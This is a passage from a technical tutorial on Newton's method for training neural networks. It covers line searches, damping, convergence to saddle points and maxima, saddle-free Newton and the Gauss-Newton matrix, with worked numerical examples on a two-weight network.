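This is the sufficient-decrease condition. Since gᵀd is negative, −ηgᵀd is the amount the loss would fall if its slope stayed constant along the step. The condition requires at least a fraction α of that decrease. Each trial needs only one more evaluation of the loss, with no new gradient or Hessian. Boyd and Vandenberghe's lecture slides for *Convex Optimization* require α to be below ½. On a quadratic, the full step achieves exactly half of the constant-slope decrease, so a larger α would reject a step that reaches the minimum.

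Beck tested Newton's method with and without a backtracking line search on √(1 + x₁²) + √(1 + x₂²), starting from (10, 10). Full steps raised the loss from 20 to 2,000 and then to two billion. With α = β = ½, backtracking halved the first step seven times, to η = 1/128, which took both coordinates to about 2.1. Newton's method with backtracking converged in 17 steps, whereas gradient descent with backtracking needed 13.

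Newton's method was so slow because α was set to ½. On this loss the full step always achieves slightly less than half the predicted decrease, so near the minimum the line search repeatedly cut the step to η = ½, and each step only halved the error. With α = 0.1, the method takes two shortened steps, with η = 1/64 and 1/32, and then three full steps, which bring both coordinates to within 10⁻⁹ of the minimum.

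With backtracking, Newton's method converges from any starting point if the loss has a minimum and its curvature is positive in every direction at every point. Convexity alone does not guarantee this. *Simple examples for the failure of Newton's method with line search* (Jarre and Toint, 2014) constructs convex losses of two weights, each with a single minimum, on which the method stalls at a point where the gradient is not zero. As the weights approach that point, the curvature along one axis tends to zero. The Newton direction turns almost parallel to that axis, and the weights stop moving along the other axis before reaching the minimum. Jarre and Toint consider the practical implications negligible.

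### Short steps far away, full steps near the minimum

Newton's method with backtracking typically goes through two phases. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe them for losses whose curvature is at least some m > 0 in every direction and whose Hessian is Lipschitz with constant M. These conditions only have to hold where the loss is no higher than at the start. The second phase begins when the length of the gradient falls below some threshold r.

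In the damped phase, where ‖g‖ ≥ r, the line search shortens most steps, and every step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount γ. This phase can therefore last no longer than (L(θ₀) − L*)/γ steps, where L(θ₀) is the starting loss and L* the lowest one. In the pure phase, where ‖g‖ < r, the line search accepts η = 1 every time and

(M/2m²)‖g_new‖ ≤ ((M/2m²)‖g‖)².

The left-hand side starts below ½ and squares at each step, so six steps take it below 10⁻¹⁹. Almost all the uncertainty about how many steps a run takes comes from the damped phase.

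Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon give the constants as r = min{1, 3(1 − 2α)}m²/M and γ = αβ²r²m/K², where K is the largest curvature. As α approaches ½, r shrinks to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any full steps, as in Beck's run. The bound on the damped phase is very loose. For m = 0.01, K = M = 1, α = 0.1 and β = ½, it allows up to 400 billion steps to reduce the loss by one unit.

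Part of the trouble is that m, M and K depend on the coordinates, although the path of Newton's method does not. Nesterov and Nemirovski removed this dependence with a condition called self-concordance, which in one dimension is

|f‴| ≤ 2(f″)^(3/2).

If a change of units multiplies x by a constant, both sides of the condition change by the same factor. The loss x − log x satisfies the condition, but log cosh x does not, because its curvature vanishes too quickly far from the minimum. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) notes that logistic regression with weight decay satisfies the condition after rescaling, under a mild assumption on the data.

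For self-concordant losses, Boyd and Vandenberghe give an upper bound of 375(L(θ₀) − L*) + 6 Newton steps, with line-search parameters α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 and a final accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰. In 150 random problems with starting gaps L(θ₀) − L* of up to about 35, Newton's method took at most about 25 steps. The bound for a gap of 35 is about 13,000 steps.

### Step lengths from a formula

A formula based on the Newton decrement, δ = √(gᵀH⁻¹g), can also replace the line search. The square of δ is twice the decrease that the quadratic model predicts for a full step. For self-concordant losses, Nesterov and Nemirovski's 1994 rule sets η = 1/(1 + δ). *Loss-Transformation Invariance in the Damped Newton Method* (2025) lists this rule among the first with a global guarantee. On x − log x at 2.5, where the full step leaves the domain, δ is 1.5 and η is 0.4, and the shortened step happens to land on the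 minimum.

Hanzely, Pasechnyuk and colleagues (2022), in *A Damped Newton Method Achieves Global O(1/k^2) and Local Quadratic Convergence Rate*, proved a stronger guarantee for the rule

η = (−1 + √(1 + 2G))/G,

where G is δ times a constant that bounds how fast the curvature changes. The rule gives η = 0.13 for G = 100, 0.73 for G = 1 and 0.995 for G = 0.01, so it moves from short steps to full ones without testing any. After k steps, the gap to the lowest loss is at most proportional to 1/k², and near the minimum convergence is quadratic. An earlier rule guaranteed only 1/√k, according to *Adaptive Optimization Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2023). *Newton Method Revisited* (2024) reaches 1/k³ for a related family of rules, under different smoothness assumptions.

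*Globally Convergent Newton Methods for Ill-conditioned Generalized Self-concordant Losses* (Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi, 2019) describes another way to keep Newton's method in its safe region. The scheme, for logistic and softmax regression, starts with a large penalty on the weights and reduces it in stages. It converges from any starting point, at a rate that worsens only with the logarithm of the condition number.

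The formulas remove the learning rate but require the constant in G, which is unknown for most losses. For logistic regression, it can be computed from the data. The third derivative of the loss with respect to the score is never larger in absolute value than the second, so the length of the longest input vector limits how fast the curvature can change as the weights move. *Generalized Self-Concordant Functions* (2017) uses that length to set the step size, and Newton's method then converges from any starting point without a line search.

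## What does the Newton step do where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues?

When H has a negative eigenvalue, the Newton step can point uphill, and shortening it doesn't correct the direction. On a convex loss, the step always points downhill, though it may be too long.

With gᵢ again the gradient's component along the unit eigenvector vᵢ, the Newton step is

d = −Σ (gᵢ/λᵢ) vᵢ.

Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηgᵢ along each eigenvector vᵢ, which is downhill. Newton's method replaces η with 1/λᵢ. A positive λᵢ changes only the length of the move, but a negative λᵢ also reverses it, so the weights move uphill along vᵢ. The Newton step goes to the flat point of the quadratic model, and when λᵢ is negative, the model along vᵢ is a parabola that opens downward, so its flat point is its top. For a given slope, the top is farther away when the curvature is closer to zero. With a slope of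 1 and a curvature of −0.01, the step moves the weights 100 units in the uphill direction.

### When the whole step points uphill

With eigenvalues of both signs, a step can move uphill along some eigenvectors and downhill along others. The net effect, to first order, depends on the sign of

gᵀd = −Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ.

Positive eigenvalues contribute negative terms and negative eigenvalues contribute positive ones. The step therefore points uphill exactly when

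Σ gᵢ²/|λᵢ| over the negative eigenvalues > Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ over the positive eigenvalues.

If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, the Newton step points downhill, as argued in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Lecture 12. Newton's Method*. If every eigenvalue is negative, the step points uphill wherever the gradient is not zero. If some are positive and some negative, the direction depends on the gradient, so one negative eigenvalue doesn't necessarily make the step point uphill.

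The loss 5x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 along x and −2 along y. At (1, 1), the gradient is (10, −2). The x component of the Newton step initially lowers the loss at a rate of 100/10 = 10, and the y component raises it at a rate of 4/2 = 2, so the step points downhill. At (0.3, 1), the gradient is (3, −2) and the rates are 0.9 and 2, so the step points uphill. Both full steps end at the saddle, where the loss is 0, so the first lowers the loss from 4 and the second raises it from −0.55.

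For any invertible Hessian, substituting the Newton step d into the quadratic model gives a predicted change in loss of ½gᵀd, where g is the gradient. The step therefore points uphill exactly when the model's value at its critical point is higher than the current loss.

Because the condition divides by |λᵢ|, weak negative curvature contributes more than strong negative curvature for the same gradient component. Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10, and a component of 0.1 along one with eigenvalue −0.01. Only about 1% of the gradient's squared length lies in the negative direction, but that direction contributes 1 to the condition and the positive direction contributes 0.1, so the step points uphill. It moves 0.1 units downhill along the first eigenvector and 10 units uphill along the second.

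With learning rate η, the model predicts a change of (η − ½η²)gᵀd in the loss, which has the same sign as gᵀd for every η between 0 and 2. If d points uphill, a smaller learning rate therefore only makes the predicted increase smaller. A backtracking line search doesn't help either, unless one of its longer trial steps passes the sufficient-decrease condition. Every short enough step uphill raises the loss by more than that condition allows, so otherwise the search never stops cutting η.

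### Why saddle points and maxima attract Newton's method

Let θ* be any critical point at which the Hessian has an inverse, and let e = θ − θ*. With learning rate η, the error formula from the convergence proof becomes

e_new = (I − ηH⁻¹H̄)e,

where H̄ is again the average Hessian between θ* and θ. Farina states this formula for minima, but its derivation uses only two facts: the gradient is zero at θ*, and H has an inverse. Close to θ*, both H and H̄ are close to the Hessian at θ*, so H⁻¹H̄ is close to the identity and

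e_new ≈ (1 − η)e.

A Newton step shrinks every component of the error by the same factor, whatever the sign of its eigenvalue. With η = 1, convergence is quadratic. The proof for minima also works for saddle points and maxima, with the smallest absolute value of an eigenvalue in place of λmin, so full Newton steps always converge to such a point when they start close enough to it.

Gradient descent, in contrast, multiplies the error along a downward direction by 1 + η|λᵢ| at each step. On x² − y² with η = 0.1, it took 26 steps to increase this error from 0.01 to 1. Newton's method with the same η takes 44 steps to reduce it from 1 back to 0.01, and the loss along that direction rises as it does so. The return takes 459 steps with η = 0.01 and one step with η = 1. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, concluded that gradient descent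 may still escape a saddle point in finite time, but that Newton's method cannot. This holds for starting points close to the saddle, but from farther away a full Newton step can jump past it.

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues used Newton's method to find saddle points in small networks because the method is attracted to them. In their analysis, Newton's method corrects gradient descent's slowness near a saddle but reverses the step along directions where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

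Gradient descent also escapes saddle points on losses that are not quadratic. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, call a critical point with at least one negative eigenvalue a strict saddle. They prove that gradient descent from a random start converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero if the learning rate is constant and less than 1/K, where K bounds the absolute curvature everywhere. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other methods that use only gradients, and counts local maxima as strict saddles. The proof relies on displacements from the saddle growing along directions of negative curvature. It can't cover Newton's method, which doesn't make displacements grow in any direction near a critical point with an invertible Hessian.

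Near a critical point, one Newton step reliably shrinks the gradient, from g to about g − ηHH⁻¹g = (1 − η)g, but the loss may rise or fall. In *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, Rowan (2025) plots 25 runs from random starts on a two-weight loss with two minima, two maxima and four saddle points, and finds no bias toward the minima.

Newton's method can still converge to a saddle point where the Hessian has no inverse. Dauphin and colleagues also consider the "monkey saddle" x³ − 3xy², whose Hessian at the origin is zero. Each full Newton step halves both coordinates, so the weights converge to the saddle linearly rather than quadratically.

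### The two-weight network

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², a saddle at (0, 0) and minima along the curve ab = 1 is small enough to work out completely. The gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), and the Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). Multiplying the Hessian by the vector (a, b) gives (3ab − 1)(b, a), which is a multiple of the gradient. The solution of Hd = −g is therefore

d = −[(ab − 1)/(3ab − 1)] (a, b),

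and a full Newton step multiplies both weights by the same number, 2ab/(3ab − 1). The weights never leave the straight line through the origin on which they start.

On the line a = b, the step is

a → 2a³/(3a² − 1).

On this line, the gradient points along (1, 1), and the curvature in that direction is 3a² − 1. The curvature is negative when a is between −1/√3 and 1/√3 (about ±0.577), and in that range the step points uphill unless a = 0. Each of four starting points gives a different outcome.

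| Start, a = b | Curvature along (1, 1) | After one full step | Loss before | Loss after | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.002 | 0.490 | 0.500 | the saddle |
| 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 | −0.40 | −0.447 | 0.320 | 0.320 | nowhere: it alternates between the two points |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.281 | 0 | the minimum (−1, −1) |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 5.4 | 0.205 | 396 | the minimum (1, 1) |

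From 0.1, two steps bring the weights to within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the saddle. From 0.5, the step starts uphill, crosses the saddle and, by luck, lands exactly on the minimum on the other side. From 0.6, the curvature is positive and the step points toward the nearest minimum, at 1, but the curvature is so small that the weights overshoot to 5.4. They then need seven more steps to get within 0.001 of the minimum.

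The cycle from 1/√5 is unstable, because any error in the starting point grows about sixfold per step. From 0.447 instead of 0.4472136, the iterates appear to cycle for two or three steps and then converge to the saddle. Starts slightly above 1/√5 reach a minimum, but which minimum they reach changes quickly with the starting point: 0.45 leads to −1, 0.46 to 1, 0.5 to −1 and 0.6 to 1. *Backtracking New Q-Newton's method* (Truong, 2022) notes that, for the standard Newton's method, the sets of starting points leading to each solution often have this kind of fractal structure.

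Cycles can also attract nearby iterates, as Truong shows with the polynomial (x² − 1)(x² + A), where A = (29 − √720)/11 ≈ 0.197. Using Newton's method to find its zeros is the same as using it to optimise a function whose derivative is this polynomial. The iterates alternate between about 0.366 and −0.366, neither of which is a critical point of that function, and runs that start close to either value converge to this cycle.

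Away from the line a = b, only the product ab matters.

| Product ab at the start | Signs of the two eigenvalues | Direction of the step | Where full steps lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | one positive, one negative | downhill | the saddle |
| 0 to 1/5 | one positive, one negative | uphill | the saddle |
| 1/5 to 1/3 | one positive, one negative | uphill | a minimum, with rare exceptions |
| 1/3 to 1 | both positive | downhill | a minimum |
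| above 1 | one positive, one negative | downhill | a minimum |

The exceptions are the starts from which some step lands exactly on ab = 1/3, where the formula divides by zero.

The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue in four of the five rows, but the step points uphill in only two. At (2, 2), for example, the eigenvalues are 11 and −3. The gradient has no component along the eigenvector for −3, so the negative eigenvalue does not affect the step, and the full step lowers the loss from 4.5 to 0.62.

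A run can end at the saddle even if the loss falls at every step. From (1, −0.9), three full Newton steps lower the loss from 1.8 to 0.74, 0.51 and 0.50, and the weights converge to (0, 0). A backtracking line search with α = 0.1 accepts all these steps because each lowers the loss enough. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 from the same start passes by the saddle and brings the loss below 0.01 in 37 steps.

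If a and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, their product is below 1/5 about 67% of the time, and Newton's method then converges to the saddle. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this share rises to 86%. Gradient descent with a learning rate small enough for its starting point converges to the saddle only if a = −b exactly, which has probability zero.

Reducing Newton's learning rate makes the saddle's region larger. With a learning rate η of at most 1, the boundary moves from ab = 1/5 to

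ab = (2 − η)/(6 − η),

which is 0.27 for η = 0.5 and approaches 1/3 as η goes to zero. The start at a = b = 0.5 has ab = 0.25. Its full step lands on a minimum, but with η = 0.5 the weights go to −0.25, then −0.106, then −0.052, and converge to the saddle. The lucky jump over the saddle needs a long step.

On the line a = b, the slope of the loss is proportional to a³ − a. Lee and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², whose derivative in y has the same form, y³ − y. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent on this function converges to the saddle only from starting points with y = 0. Full Newton steps converge to it from every starting point with |y| < 1/√5, because y follows the same iteration as a.

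### Zero eigenvalues

An eigenvalue λᵢ that changes from positive to negative as the weights move has to pass through zero. Near zero, the step component −gᵢ/λᵢ is huge, and it changes sign when λᵢ does. In the two-weight network, a full step from a = b = 0.57 moves both weights to about −15, while a full step from a = b = 0.58 moves them to about 42.

When an eigenvalue of H is zero, H has no inverse. Whether the equation Hd = −g still has a solution depends on gᵢ, the gradient's component along the corresponding eigenvector. If gᵢ is zero, there are infinitely many solutions, because the step d can have any component along that eigenvector. If gᵢ is not zero, there are none, because the quadratic model has a constant, nonzero slope in that direction.

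At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the gradient is zero, so the Newton equation has infinitely many solutions. This minimum lies on the curve ab = 1, and Pascanu and colleagues call such a connected set of minima a gutter. The theorem on quadratic convergence doesn't cover these minima, but Newton's method still converges quadratically in this network because the gradient's component along the flat direction goes to zero together with the eigenvalue. However, a program that doesn't use the simplified formula ends up dividing one rounding error by another.

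The usual substitute for H⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse H⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros as they are. According to *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026), −H⁺g is the shortest of the steps d that come closest to solving Hd = −g, and it solves the equation exactly only when g lies in the range of H, meaning that g has no component along any eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

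If the whole gradient lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, the pseudoinverse step is zero and Newton's method stops, even though the loss still has a slope. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call these points gradient-flat in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. The two-weight network has one at a = b = 1/√3, where the loss is 0.22 and the gradient has length 0.54. Gradient descent would continue from there to the minimum.

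Frye and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the function

¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function's only critical point is a minimum at (−3, 0), where its value is 6.25. At (√2, 0), its value is 47.7 and the curvature along x is zero, but the slope is 3.3. The version of Newton's method tested uses a line search that accepts a step if it shortens the gradient. The gradient's length has a local minimum at (√2, 0), so some runs slowed down and oscillated around this gradient-flat point, while others reached the true minimum.

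Full Newton steps without a line search are more erratic on this function. From (2, 0), they take x to 1.17, 3.04, 2.17, 1.41 and then 73. The steps can't converge anywhere on the right-hand side, because it has no critical point.

Rounding makes exact zeros unlikely in computer arithmetic, but, as Frye and colleagues note, approximately the same difficulty arises wherever most of the gradient lies along directions with almost no curvature.

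### A textbook run that ends on a maximum

An earlier edition of Dive into Deep Learning runs Newton's method on f(x) = x cos(0.15πx) from x = 10. The nearest minimum is at x = 7.27, but after ten full steps the method reaches x = 26.83, a local maximum.

| Step | x | f(x) | Slope | Curvature | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.71 | 0.94 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | −3.5 | −2.37 | 0.12 | +20.0 |
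| 2 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 9.05 | −3.25 | +2.8 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 24.0 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 26.80 | 26.7 | 0.20 | −6.00 | +0.03 |

In the textbook's run, the second derivative is positive at the first two points, and both steps point toward the minimum at 7.27. The first step overshoots it by 2.27 and lands where the second derivative is only 0.12. Dividing a moderate slope by this small number produces a jump of 20 units, past the next maximum and the next minimum. The textbook introduces the run with a warning that a negative second derivative can send the step uphill, which it calls "a fatal flaw of the algorithm", but this affects the run only once it reaches x = 25, after which every step moves toward the maximum.

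The textbook repeats the run with η = 0.5, which ends at 7.27. The first step goes from 10 to 7.5, where the curvature is 1.9, and each later step roughly halves the remaining distance to the minimum. The curvature is positive from about x = 4.86 to 10.79, and the shorter steps keep x well inside this interval. Even η = 0.9 would have been enough, since its first step ends at 5.5, where the curvature is 0.55, compared with 0.12 where the full step ends.

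The lower learning rate works because the run begins in a region of positive curvature, where the full step has the right direction but is too long. From x = 12, where the curvature is −1.6, steps with η = 0.5 instead go to 13.3 and 13.5 and converge to the local maximum at 13.66, while the function rises from 9.7 to 13.5. A smaller η would lead to the same maximum in more steps.

### Which failures a smaller learning rate can prevent

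| Failure | Cause | Example | Effect of a smaller learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill step | negative eigenvalues outweigh positive ones in Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ | a = b = 0.1: loss rises from 0.490 to 0.500 | a smaller rise per step |
| Attraction to a saddle or maximum | near a critical point, the error shrinks by 1 − η in every direction | (1, −0.9) converges to (0, 0) | slower approach; in the two-weight network, also more starts that lead to the saddle |
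| Blow-up near zero curvature | λᵢ is close to zero but gᵢ is not | a = b = 0.6: loss rises from 0.20 to 396 | prevents it if the step points downhill and η is small enough |
| Cycling | a step leads back to an earlier point | a = b = 1/√5 alternates in sign | in the two-weight network, moves the cycle to other starting points |
| Singular Hessian | an eigenvalue is exactly zero | a = b = 1/√3: Hd = −g has no solution | none |

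## How can the step be made to go downhill again?

Shortening an uphill step leaves it uphill, so the fix must change the matrix that multiplies the gradient. If that matrix is positive-definite, the step is guaranteed to go downhill unless the gradient is zero. Damping, saddle-free Newton and the Gauss-Newton method each replace H with a positive-definite matrix. Trust regions and cubic regularisation keep H but limit the length of the step, which is equivalent to damping with an automatically chosen μ.

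In the two-weight network at a = b = 0.1, the loss is 0.490, the gradient is −0.099 for each weight, and the curvature along (1, 1) is −0.97. The gradient lies entirely along (1, 1), so a method that takes the curvature in that direction to be c changes each weight by 0.099/c. Newton's method uses c = −0.97, which moves each weight 0.102 toward the saddle. A positive c moves the weights the other way, toward the nearest minimum, where each weight is 0.9 larger, so c = 0.11 would reach it exactly. If c is positive but below about 0.076, the step overshoots so far that the loss ends higher than it started.

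### Damping

Damping adds a positive number μ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it:

d = −(H + μI)⁻¹g = −Σ [gᵢ/(λᵢ + μ)] vᵢ.

Adding μI to the Hessian raises every eigenvalue by μ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. If μ is larger than −λmin, all the eigenvalues are positive and the step goes downhill along every eigenvector. At the test point, this requires μ > 0.97.

| Damping μ | Curvature used, μ − 0.97 | Each weight after one step | Loss after one step |
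|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −0.002 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.111 | 0.488 |
| 0.96 | −0.01 | −9.8 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.4 | 56 |
| 1.08 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.196 | 0.462 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 0.111 | 0.488 |

With μ = 0.5 the step still starts uphill. It crosses the saddle and ends slightly farther out on the other side, so the small fall in the loss is luck. Too little damping can be worse than none, because it moves an eigenvalue that was well below zero close to zero. When μ is just above 0.97, the step points downhill but is enormous.

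When μ is much larger than every |λᵢ|, H + μI is nearly μI, and the step becomes gradient descent with learning rate 1/μ. At μ = 10, each weight moves by 0.0110, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 would move it by 0.0099. So μ controls the step size, as a learning rate does. But a learning rate shortens every component of the Newton step by the same factor, while damping multiplies the component along vᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ). With μ = 0.1, a direction of curvature 10 keeps 99% of its Newton step and a direction of curvature 0.01 keeps 9%. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* recommends damping over rescaling because rescaling also shortens the components that were already sensible.

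Adding μI to H makes the step depend on the units again. If the loss is multiplied by ten, μ must also be multiplied by ten to give the same step. A linear change of coordinates θ = Aφ turns H into AᵀHA but leaves μI unchanged, so damped Newton follows the same path only if A is a rotation or a reflection. Gradient descent has the same limitation.

No single μ suits a whole run. At the minimum (1, 1), the curvature along the line a = b is 2, so a step with μ = 2 only halves the error there, whereas an undamped step would square it. The usual remedy, the Levenberg-Marquardt rule, compares the actual fall in the loss with the fall predicted by the quadratic model. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) describes the rule as a matter of trust in the model, and lowers the damping when the predictions are good and raises it when they are bad. *Efficient Subsampled Gauss-Newton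 and Natural Gradient Methods for Training Neural Networks* (2019) also gives the damping a small positive floor, which keeps the matrix invertible.

The rule works only if the matrix is already positive definite. At the test point, the undamped model predicts that the Newton step will raise the loss by 0.0101, and the loss rises by 0.0099. The ratio of actual to predicted change is 0.98, so a program that checked only this ratio would rate the model as excellent and reduce the damping further, even as the loss rose.

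### How damping changes a saddle point

Near a critical point, the gradient's component along vᵢ is λᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the error in that direction. A damped step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the error by

1 − ηλᵢ/(λᵢ + μ).

For positive λᵢ and η = 1 this is μ/(λᵢ + μ), which is below 1, so the error shrinks. For negative λᵢ, damping reliably moves the weights downhill, away from the saddle, only if μ > |λᵢ|, which makes the fraction negative and the factor greater than 1. If μ < |λᵢ|, the step still heads toward the saddle. Small steps then converge to it along that direction. Full steps overshoot, and when μ is more than half of |λᵢ| they land farther away than they started, as at μ = 0.5 in the table.

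One strongly negative eigenvalue therefore sets the damping for all the others. Dauphin and colleagues object that a large μ makes the step small in many other directions. Suppose a saddle has downward curvatures of −1 and −0.01, and μ = 2. With each full step, the error doubles in the first direction but grows by only 0.5% in the second. There it takes 919 steps to grow a hundredfold, almost as many as gradient descent needs with η = 0.5.

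### Saddle-free Newton

Saddle-free Newton replaces each eigenvalue of H with its absolute value. The resulting matrix, |H|, has the same eigenvectors as H, and the step is

d = −η|H|⁻¹g = −η Σ (gᵢ/|λᵢ|) vᵢ.

Since gᵀd = −η Σ gᵢ²/|λᵢ|, the step goes downhill along every eigenvector. Wherever H is positive definite, it is the ordinary Newton step, so it keeps quadratic convergence near such a minimum. Close to a saddle, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 − η in directions that curve upward and by 1 + η in directions that curve downward, however weak the curvature. With η = 1, the distance along either of the two downward directions above grows more than a hundredfold in seven steps.

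At the test point, the step moves each weight to 0.202, and the loss falls to 0.460. Further full steps move each weight to 0.423, 1.172, 1.032 and 1.001. From (1, −0.9), Newton's method converged to the saddle, although the loss fell at every step. The saddle-free method reaches a minimum from the same start. Its loss is below 0.01 after four full steps, while gradient descent at η = 0.1 takes 37.

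The absolute value corrects the sign of each component but not its size, so the step still becomes very large near zero curvature. At a = b = 0.57, the curvature along the line is −0.025, and a full saddle-free step moves each weight to 15.8 and raises the loss from 0.23 to about 31,000. Adding damping to |H| limits the step. With μ = 1, each weight moves to 0.945 and the loss falls to 0.006. Damping H itself requires a μ large enough to outweigh any negative eigenvalues, but |H| has none, so any positive μ points the step downhill.

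Some starting points still lead to a saddle. Kohler, Adolphs and Lucchi (2019) note in *Adaptive norms for deep learning with regularized Newton methods* that these are the same points from which gradient descent leads to a saddle, including the saddle itself, where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight network, these points form the line a = −b.

### Where the absolute values come from

Replacing H with |H| looks arbitrary away from a critical point, since |H| is not the curvature of the loss. Dauphin and colleagues derive it from a question about the linear model, L + gᵀd: how far can a step go before this model becomes unreliable? They measure the error by the curvature term that the linear model leaves out, and minimise gᵀd subject to

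½|dᵀHd| ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the discrepancy they are willing to accept. This constraint is hard to work with. It also fails to limit some steps at all when H is indefinite. On the loss 5x² − y², for example, the upward and downward curvature cancel exactly along (1, √5), so a step of any length in that direction satisfies it.

The derivation therefore uses an upper bound. Writing zᵢ for the component of d along vᵢ gives

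|dᵀHd| = |Σ λᵢzᵢ²| ≤ Σ |λᵢ|zᵢ² = dᵀ|H|d.

The constraint becomes dᵀ|H|d ≤ Δ, with the factor ½ absorbed into Δ. The lowest value of a linear function on this ellipsoid lies on its boundary, at a point where g is a negative multiple of |H|d. The solution is

d = −√(Δ/(gᵀ|H|⁻¹g)) · |H|⁻¹g.

The ellipsoid is long in directions where the curvature is small in absolute value and short where it is large. The argument justifies the step's direction, but the step's length depends on Δ, which Dauphin and colleagues fold into the learning rate. The user therefore still has to choose a learning rate.

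### Making saddle-free steps affordable

Hessian-vector products give Hv but not |H|v, and computing |H| exactly requires a full eigendecomposition, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n weights. Dauphin and colleagues instead take the step in a Krylov subspace, the set of all linear combinations of g, Hg, H²g and so on up to some power. The Lanczos method builds k perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, using one Hessian-vector product for each. If these vectors are the columns of V, the Hessian restricted to the subspace is the k × k matrix VᵀHV. The algorithm diagonalises this small matrix and replaces its eigenvalues with their absolute values. It then tries several damping values, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and converts the step back to the full set of weights.

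The method adds the previous search direction to the subspace. It used 500 vectors for an autoencoder with seven hidden layers. Arjovsky (2015) says in *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* that, with k vectors and n weights, time grows as k²n and memory as kn, and that a useful k is too large for big networks. For a billion weights, 500 vectors at four bytes per number fill two terabytes. The Lanczos method approximates the largest positive and negative eigenvalues best, so a subspace of this size may miss weak negative curvature, where saddle-free Newton has its greatest advantage.

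Arjovsky's alternative stores only a few vectors. It relies on the identity |H| = (H²)^½, which holds because squaring an eigenvalue and taking the positive root gives its absolute value. The algorithm computes |H|g by solving a differential equation whose solution at time 1 is (H²)^½g, then solves H²d = −|H|g with conjugate gradients. Both parts use only products of H with vectors, but one step can take thousands of these products, and the condition number of H² is the square of that of |H|. In *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks*, Oldewage, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2023) also start from H², but they approximate its inverse square root with the first terms of an infinite series.

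A substitute that needs less computation takes the absolute values of only the Hessian's diagonal entries. The optimiser in *SASSHA* (2025) does this, and a ResNet-32 image network trained without the absolute values ended at a saddle point. But the diagonal entries can all be positive even where the loss has negative curvature. At the test point, both are 0.01, and the eigenvalue −0.97 comes from the off-diagonal entries. Dividing the gradient by the diagonal without damping would move each weight by 9.9, to 10, where the loss is 4,900.

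### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The Gauss-Newton method removes negative curvature by leaving out the part of the Hessian that contains it. For one training example, let z = f(θ) be the vector of network outputs and ℓ(z) the loss as a function of those outputs. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The chain rule gives the gradient g = Jᵀ∇ℓ. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives two terms:

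H = JᵀH_ℓJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²fⱼ.

Here H_ℓ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²fⱼ is the Hessian of output j with respect to the weights. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the remaining sum multiplies the slope of the loss by the curvature of the network. For a training set, both terms are averages over the examples.

For any direction v,

vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀH_ℓ(Jv),

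so G is positive semidefinite whenever H_ℓ is. With the squared error ½‖z − y‖², H_ℓ is the identity, and vᵀGv is the squared length of Jv. With cross-entropy, H_ℓ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. For any vector u,

uᵀH_ℓu = Σ pⱼuⱼ² − (Σ pⱼuⱼ)².

This is the variance of a number that takes the value uⱼ with probability pⱼ, and a variance cannot be negative. So if H has negative curvature in some direction, that curvature must come from the dropped sum. The sum is zero if the slope of the loss is zero for every output of every example, so G equals H when the network fits the training data perfectly.

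In the two-weight network, the output is ab and J is the row (b, a). G has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and the dropped term is (ab − 1) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The curvatures at the test point are as follows.

| Direction | Gauss-Newton matrix | Dropped term | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.02 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Dropping the second term removes positive curvature as well as negative, so G is not an upper bound on H.

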